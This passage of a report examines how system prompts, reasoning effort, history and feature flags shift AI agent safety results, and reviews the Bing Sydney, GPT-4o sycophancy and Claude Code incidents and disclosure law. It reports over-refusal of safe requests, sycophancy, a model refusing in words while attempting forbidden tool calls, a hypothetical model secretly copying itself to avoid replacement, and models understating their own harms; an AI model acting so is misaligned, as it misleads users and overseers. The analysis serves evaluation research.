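| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The safety text helped every model. Encouraging tool use lowered the score for five models but raised DeepSeek's by 29 points. DeepSeek called fewer tools when encouraged to use them, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. A developer who had tested only the other five models would have wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's score would fall.

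A safety instruction can also improve one kind of result while worsening another. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail, on 13 models. They separated a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, *d*′, from its reluctance to refuse, *c*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

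*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed *c*, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 when the prompt gave priority to answering and 0.302 when it gave priority to refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. More detailed prompts also lowered *c*, but *d*′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, stayed at about 2.4. For a model with a *d*′ of exactly 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. A developer who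 tested the new prompt only on harmful requests would see the improvement but miss the increase in refusals of safe ones. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, and none of the 13 models ran as an agent.

Two prompt changes can also interact. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's prompt independently and measured recall, the share of genuine cases that a detector catches. With a neutral system prompt, a security-minded user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-minded system prompt, the same change lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%. Adding the separate effects would predict 113%. Recall had to fall short of that because it cannot exceed 100%, but this limit does not explain why it dropped. Testing each flag by itself would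 miss this kind of interaction between flags.

### Changing the history and the reasoning effort

An agent's earlier work in a session can also affect how safely it behaves. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' safety at the start of a session and after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, behaved safely 14.8% of the time at the start and 87.4% after 20 tasks, even with a safety instruction in its system prompt. Qwen3 4B rose from 68.9% to 86.9%. The newer Qwen3.5 9B barely changed, so the effect may not apply to current large models. If it does, a flag that clears an agent's history between tasks could make it less safe again, and a test that starts every task in a new session could make the product look less safe than it is.

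A longer history is not always safer. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reviews work which found that attackers get round a model's safeguards more easily over a long conversation.

More reasoning improved safety in one experiment and reduced it in another. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the evidence of a harmful aim through long texts, so the model had to infer the aim. The safety score rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) sent about 2,000 harmful requests to three Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of harmful answers for all three, from 30.9% to 41.5% for the largest.

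The tasks may explain the difference. More reasoning helps when the model has to discover that a request is harmful, but it can also lead the model to justify answering. The experiments also used different models, which may be the cause instead. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which varied reasoning effort on 285 dilemmas, found changes in several models but no pattern that held for all of them. A developer who lowers the default effort to save money therefore cannot tell from these results whether the agent will become less safe.

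### Can a questionnaire stand in for an agent?

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these questionnaires are invalid as tests of how safe an agent is. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to infer the planned replacement from e-mails, chat messages about lunch, and a folder of files.

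Their argument is that a questionnaire can measure an agent's safety only if two assumptions hold. The model's answers have to carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and its behaviour has to carry over from one situation to another. They concentrate on the scaffold and give four reasons for doubt:

- Inputs: a questionnaire supplies a short description that highlights the moral issue, while an agent receives a stream of mostly irrelevant information.
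- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent builds its own sequence of actions.
- Interaction: a questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent reacts to the results of its actions.
- Processing: a scaffold adds memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

The best objection is that a test need not resemble what it predicts. A personality questionnaire, for example, can predict who will talk to strangers at a party. The chat model and the agent also share the same weights, so a stable tendency could appear in both. Some evidence supports this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of their further choices. In *AgentHabit* (2026), the behaviour a model named as typical of itself was its most common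 behaviour as an agent 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guesses.

The objection is right that differences alone cannot show that questionnaires fail, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is empirical and still open. But most recent measurements support their view. Consistent preferences are of little use to an evaluator if the agent does not act on them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models in strategic games favoured their own payoff more strongly than their stated preferences implied. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found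 that, for several traits, models that scored themselves higher showed less of the trait.

The most informative test is in *Strangers to Themselves*, where Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured models on nine behavioural evaluations and asked them to predict their own results in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Models also understated their own harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour, but argue that such studies need to rule out general knowledge about AI as the explanation. If a model's answers describe AI agents in general, they are unlikely to show how a particular flag changes a particular product.

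These results concern what models say about themselves. A test that sends a real harmful request and records whether the model complies is better evidence, at least about chat. It may still mislead about agents, because a model can refuse in words while carrying out the request. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs with the text that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and still attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of those 266.

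Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a safety test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test detects the misbehavior under several scaffolds, it has at least some construct validity. A developer could run the same check with a flag on and off to find out whether the test still works in the new configuration.

### Which changes look harmless

Adding steps to a scaffold appears to do little harm if every step keeps the full task and the instructions stay neutral. When Gringras ran questions through a chain of four calls with minimal added instructions, accuracy on the bias benchmark changed by less than four points for all six models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed scores on a mixed set of questions by −0.4 to +5.5 points. In a small test on 50 questions, scores fell 4 points with a map-reduce scaffold from the commercial framework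 LangChain, which included the original question in every call, and 28 points with Gringras's own version.

Monitoring that the model cannot detect also appears to have little effect on safety results. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, it changed no model's score by more than 2.7 points, and the model's input was the same with or without it. Swapping one general-purpose system prompt for another may also have little effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, found no consistent difference between prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it compared them on only 50 samples.

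Finding no difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. Suppose a flag has no effect on an agent that behaves safely 76% of the time. A developer would need about 7,800 independent runs with the flag on, and as many with it off, to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than two percentage points at the usual 5% error rate.

Changes that remove information from part of the task, or tell the model how to decide, appear to affect safety results. In Gringras's four-call chain, replacing the neutral instructions with aggressive ones to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2.3 to 22 points, even with the same number of calls. The models became too cautious and more often answered that they could not tell, even when the text contained the answer. Changes to reasoning effort and conversation history also belong in this group because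 their effects are large in some models and hard to predict.

These experiments do not measure the effects of several changes that matter in agent products. None isolates the effect of adding a single tool, letting the agent run commands without approval, or raising the threshold of a safety filter, and none tests whether people catch fewer mistakes when an agent's plans are shorter. Gringras's benchmarks do not cover help with weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception by the model, so the small average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are not evidence about those risks.

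## Cases in which testing missed a change

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed a product, missed a fault and later had to explain it. These cases help show how a developer comes to release a bad change, while laboratory experiments show only how much a change in configuration can matter. Microsoft's and OpenAI's cases involved chatbots rather than agents, but developers change both kinds of product in the same ways.

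### A Bing chatbot in India

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users soon got hostile and bizarre replies. The chatbot called itself Sydney in a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and told him that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*.

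A user in India had apparently discovered these problems three months earlier. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied in part, "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resemble those that Roose and others got. Semafor found another post asking Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The support representative did not seem to know about the chatbot and asked whether the problem concerned Bing.

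Microsoft had not mentioned an Indian trial when it launched the preview. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's post on February 20, 2023, and Microsoft confirmed the trial that week. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Public tests in a few countries followed in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023). Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes another version of the statement, in which Microsoft said only that testing began "more than a year ago".

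Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The trial had therefore produced a warning that doesn't seem to have reached the people in charge of the product. A few forum posts are weak evidence of how often the chatbot behaved this way, and Microsoft has not published a rate.

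In 2022 Microsoft gave Bing users in India GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without telling them. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the findings.

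The summary does not make clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that nobody told the company's leadership at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from less senior staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the test at a meeting of the company's board, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

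Shaw's denial was wrong. Microsoft's other statements could all be accurate and still mislead. The chat feature may well have used earlier models in 2020, but that does not show which model it used in 2022. In a submission to the UK government, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the joint board had set up its processes in 2021 and had reviewed GPT-4. The board could have reviewed it after the Indian test and before the February preview. Microsoft also wrote that certain model capabilities trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". This rule protects the first users only if the company counts a test on them as a release.

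The Indian test resembles Case D, in which a developer serves a different model to some users under the same product name. Nobody has established whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model, because Microsoft used the name Sydney for several years. If Microsoft had recorded the model version with each complaint, it could have answered the question immediately.

Microsoft tested the chatbot before the February preview. It describes extensive red teaming, with testers trying to provoke failures first in the model and then, over many rounds, in the application. Some testers behaved like ordinary users instead of attackers. But after the launch, Jordi Ribas, the vice-president responsible for search, found that very long conversations could confuse the model and change its tone, and Microsoft capped their length. Before the launch, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing the inaccurate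 and strange responses might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lokmat Times summarises in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

Microsoft said that by October 2023 it was updating its measurements of Bing's chatbot each time the product changed. This is better than reviewing each model once, provided that "the product" includes versions available in only one country.

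### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI followed its usual review process before it updated GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update still made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the review:

1. Offline evaluations ran the model on stored sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also tested its personality.
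2. Expert testers talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
3. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, for example about suicide. Models that might have dangerous new capabilities got further tests and red teaming.
4. A small A/B test compared the model with the existing one on users' ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how they used the product.

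OpenAI ran the A/B test after the safety checks. The offline evaluations generally looked fine, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" or worried about a change in tone. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured it. Yet staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

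OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague worry against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is easy to understand, since blocking every update that felt slightly odd would block a lot of harmless ones. A sycophancy test would have turned the testers' impression into a result that OpenAI could compare with the others.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem together. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. These were changes to training, so feature flags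 could not have undone them one by one, but flags can also cause problems in combination that they don't cause alone.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle. It did not announce the change proactively and did not explain enough about what had changed in its release notes. By Sunday, staff could see from users' feedback and early usage that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the configuration remotely was the fastest remedy available, as it often is. But a one-day rollout gives a developer little chance to stop early, and this problem took about three days to become clear.

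OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, and to consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early.

A cancelled release suggests that OpenAI has kept the promise about blocking launches. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October, as Prokerala reports in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. In early 2025, by contrast, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mainly to track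 progress. But Astra was a named model with a planned launch, so its cancellation is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats small, unannounced updates, and it is not evidence about sycophancy tests.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Three of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 made the agent worse at coding, and one apparently also used up customers' allowances faster. These were failures of quality rather than safety, but they are useful for judging safety tests because Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how each one got past the company's checks.

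The first change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the decision in a notice inside the product. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless lists this among the problems that internal testing failed to catch.

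The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of recent input, called a cache, which makes the next turn cheaper. The cache expires when a session is idle, and the servers must process the whole history again when the session resumes. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume.

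The program was meant to delete the reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning about the current step. Users saw the agent repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

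Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages, and ran only for staff. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when it tested the public build. Anthropic has promised to have more staff use that build, which is sensible but would probably not have been enough to catch this bug.

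The fault appeared only when at least three conditions coincided: the new deletion code was running, the session had been idle for an hour, and the display change was not hiding the bug. Testing every pair of settings could have missed it, even if testers had included an idle hour as a setting. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

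### Removing one line at a time

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and used ablation, in which a tester runs an evaluation with the full prompt, reruns it with each line removed in turn, and compares the scores. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

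Ablation suits this kind of fault because it measures a line's effect with all the other lines in place. Anthropic concluded that the limits caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so a test that added them to an older prompt might have missed the problem. However, if two lines have the same bad effect and either could cause it alone, deleting only one won't reveal the fault. A developer who tests many lines on many evaluations will also see some drops in score by chance, although a drop of the same size in two models is less likely to be due to chance.

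A 3% drop is also easy to miss in a small evaluation. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% error rate, a tester would need about 3,760 independent tasks with the line and as many without it. Running the same tasks both ways can reduce that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could easily show no regression.

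Users revealed the problem before Anthropic's tests did, through complaints and posts of reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic gave, though Anthropic has not verified all of Laurenzo's claims. Such an audit can show that behaviour changed, but it cannot separate the effects of three overlapping causes.

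Some users' complaints remain unresolved. One reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the output could have improved for other reasons. A recording of the program's traffic would be much better evidence. Anthropic's account does not cover other users' reports that Claude Code passes more subtasks than they expected to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

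Anthropic has committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing ablations. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less capable, with a "soak period" during which faults can appear. The company has not specified which evaluations it will use, but if they include safety evaluations, this would close much of the gap for changes like Case A's shorter plans.

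### What an A/B test can show about safety

An A/B test assigns users to groups at random, so if one group has many more failures than the other, the change being tested very probably caused the difference. Such evidence would have helped Anthropic in March 2026. Its changes affected different users at different times, which looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and at first the company could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. If it had withheld each change from a random group of users, it could have compared complaints with and without the change.

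Live tests also reach far more sessions than laboratory tests. If a change causes a serious failure in 1 of 10,000 sessions, a live test arm with 100,000 sessions will have about ten failures. A laboratory evaluation of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of having none and missing the problem.

Those ten failures would be too few to detect in an average rating. If users rate sessions from 1 to 5 and each failure turns a 5 into a 1, the average falls by 4 × 0.0001, or 0.0004 points. With 100,000 rated sessions in each arm and a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2/100,000), or about 0.0045 points, which is more than ten times the fall. The developer would need about 98 million sessions per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

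Counting the failures directly is much more efficient. If all ten occur in the changed arm and none in an ordinary arm of equal size, the probability of such a lopsided result by chance is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. Someone has to find the failures first, but a filter that catches every real failure and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions would give staff a manageable 110 or so sessions to read.

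Even a direct count of failures is weak evidence when the change makes an existing failure more common. Suppose the ordinary arm has five failures and the changed arm has ten. The apparent risk has doubled, but if the arms were equally safe, 15 failures would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. The developer would need a larger test, and more people would encounter the failure during it.

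More data doesn't help if the test measures the wrong outcome. A bigger A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have shown with more confidence that users liked it. Flattery can raise ratings while harming the people who give them, so the measure was misleading. The measures in Anthropic's plan-mode test had a related weakness. Some harms also appear only after the test ends, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a security hole that an agent leaves in a company's code.

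An A/B test can support a claim about safety if the developer decides in advance which harmful outcome to look for, has a way to detect it, and runs the test long enough for it to occur. Ratings and usage figures alone are not enough. Unlike in a laboratory evaluation, each failure counted in an A/B test has happened to a real user, usually one who never agreed to take part.

### Problems that only users find

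Developers can defend live testing by arguing that it finds problems no laboratory test would. The GPT-4o update is good evidence for this. OpenAI realised only after the update how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Testers cannot easily write an evaluation for a use they don't know about. Real users also hold very long conversations, leave sessions open over lunch and combine features in ways a tester would not think of.

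But laboratory testing could have found much of what went wrong in these cases. Anthropic detected the effect of the length limits as soon as it ran a broader evaluation. It could have looked for the caching bug by leaving test sessions idle with the display experiment turned off. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. The Bing trial in India supports Scott's view that real use reveals what testing misses, but the trial revealed the problem in November 2022, and Microsoft still launched in February 2023.

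Live testing makes most sense after the laboratory tests, starting with a few users and with staff who read complaints and can stop the test. The alpha phase that OpenAI proposed would also help because volunteers know they have an experimental version and are more likely to report odd behaviour as a possible fault. But they are likely to be more experienced and sceptical than the average user, so a sycophantic model might do little harm to them and much more to someone who relies on it for advice during a crisis.

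## What the law requires developers to disclose

The main AI laws require large developers to report to a regulator or the public, but rarely to tell users that their version is experimental. Most of the duties apply to the model rather than to the agent product built around it.

As of December 2026, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

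### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the ten commitments that concern these risks.

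Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). By August 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

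The chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but Samwald and colleagues use "model" broadly enough that two versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Developers must also consider the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it. The Code therefore covers much of an agent product's configuration, though not the product itself.

A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes:

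- the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and circumstances allow it to do);
- how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it;
- the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ;
- how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse and the system prompt.

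The Code asks for "the system prompt", in the singular, but an agent product may have a different prompt for each arm of an A/B test and another for staff. All of these fit the Code's definition, which covers instructions and context that the model receives before a user interaction begins. Instructions that the product adds later, for example when a user enters plan mode, might not fit it.

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to requiring tests of switched-off features. A signatory's tests must match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", and must take account of integrations that are "planned or considered". A developer that has shipped a background agent behind a flag has considered using it, so the developer must check whether its tests gave the model comparable tools before turning the flag on.

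These tests concern only systemic risks. Every signatory must examine four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks. An agent that deletes one company's database seriously harms that company, but the risk is probably not systemic, so the Code would not require a test for it.

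### Events that require an updated report

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. It gives five examples of such grounds. The flags in this table are hypothetical:

| Ground for an update | How a flag might be involved |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true | The developer's case assumed that the agent asks before it runs commands, and a flag stops it asking |
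| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially | A flag adds tools or raises the reasoning effort |
| The model's use or its integration into AI systems changes materially | A flag connects the agent to e-mail |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | A flag turns off a filter, and someone nearly succeeds in a large cyberattack |
| Developments materially undermine the external validity of the tests | A flag moves most users to a scaffold that the developer did not test |

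The second ground mentions an increase in computing power at the time of use but not a decrease, so no example covers a developer that lowers the default reasoning effort to save money. The list is not exhaustive, though, and lower effort made models less safe in one of the experiments described earlier.

For most updates, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report. But if it deliberately changes a model and makes the change available on the market, it must finish both first. The Code sets no minimum number of users, so a test on 1% of customers could require an updated report beforehand. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption.

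Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months. One exception applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. This is stricter than the exception in OpenAI's own framework, which concerns only capabilities. A flag that makes an agent delete files more readily changes a propensity, so it would normally rule out the Code's exception. A developer could read "and/or" to mean that one unchanged item is enough, but then almost any model would qualify for the exception.

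The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. It can also ask for a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and how the software components work together. An official could reasonably use this provision to request a list of an agent's flags.

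The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but they would not necessarily be in an experimental arm with shorter plans when they test either one. A developer could therefore describe an experiment fully to the AI Office without users or outside evaluators knowing about it.

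### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general coding agent isn't normally high-risk, but an agent sold for recruitment would be. Before release, the provider of a high-risk system carries out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

A later change is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. The test applies to the whole system, so a new prompt, tool or permission can meet it even if the weights stay the same.

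If the provider of a recruitment agent assesses it with both long and short plans and records both in the technical documentation, the provider can later switch some recruiters to short plans without making a substantial modification, because it planned the change. If the provider had assessed only long plans, the same switch could be a substantial modification if short plans left recruiters unable to oversee the agent properly. Under Article 43, planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release are also not substantial modifications if the provider recorded them in the first assessment. Medical-device regulators treat planned changes in a similar way.

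The exemption for planned changes gives developers a reason to list and test their flags before release. But the lists would go in documents meant for regulators, so users would still not know which version they had.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act contain the clearest consent requirement of the laws covered here. They let providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. A national authority must approve the plan, and the test can normally last up to six months. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

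These articles fit an A/B test in a released product badly. A developer can argue that they no longer apply once the product is on the market. On a stricter view, an arm that substantially modifies the system is in effect a new, unassessed system, so the developer needs either a new assessment or the consent of the people in that arm. Neither view would require consent for a trivial change.

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. The proposal would not postpone the duties of companies with systemic-risk models.

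### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The details below come from the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card.

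Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. They don't have to name the system prompt, tools or flags they tested. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

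Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a "third party" use the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Supplying a model does not count if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give a model to a testing firm or a government institute without publishing a report first, which is sensible because the report is supposed to include the test results.

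The exclusion becomes a problem if it also covers experiments on customers. A company that runs an A/B test of a new model could say that its primary purpose is to evaluate the model. If that argument worked, the company could serve the model to every customer for months without publishing anything, as long as it continued to collect measurements. The better reading is that the company has deployed the model because customers receive it to do their own work, even if the company also wants to learn from the results.

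SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a change is large enough to require a new report. One company could count any new fine-tuning, and another could count only a large gain on tests of dangerous capabilities. AEI defends this kind of law by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair argument against setting a numerical threshold in the statute, but the law then lets the company that wants to avoid a report decide when one is required.

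California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, that is 0.2% of revenue. A developer that wrote a narrow test for "substantially modified" in its framework could follow it and avoid the penalty.

A separate provision, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, might cover some hidden modes. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a system card described a bioweapons filter as always on, while a flag turned it off for some customers, the statement would be misleading. The law is less clear about a statement that was true at release but became false when the developer changed the flag a month later.

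SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

### New York and federal law

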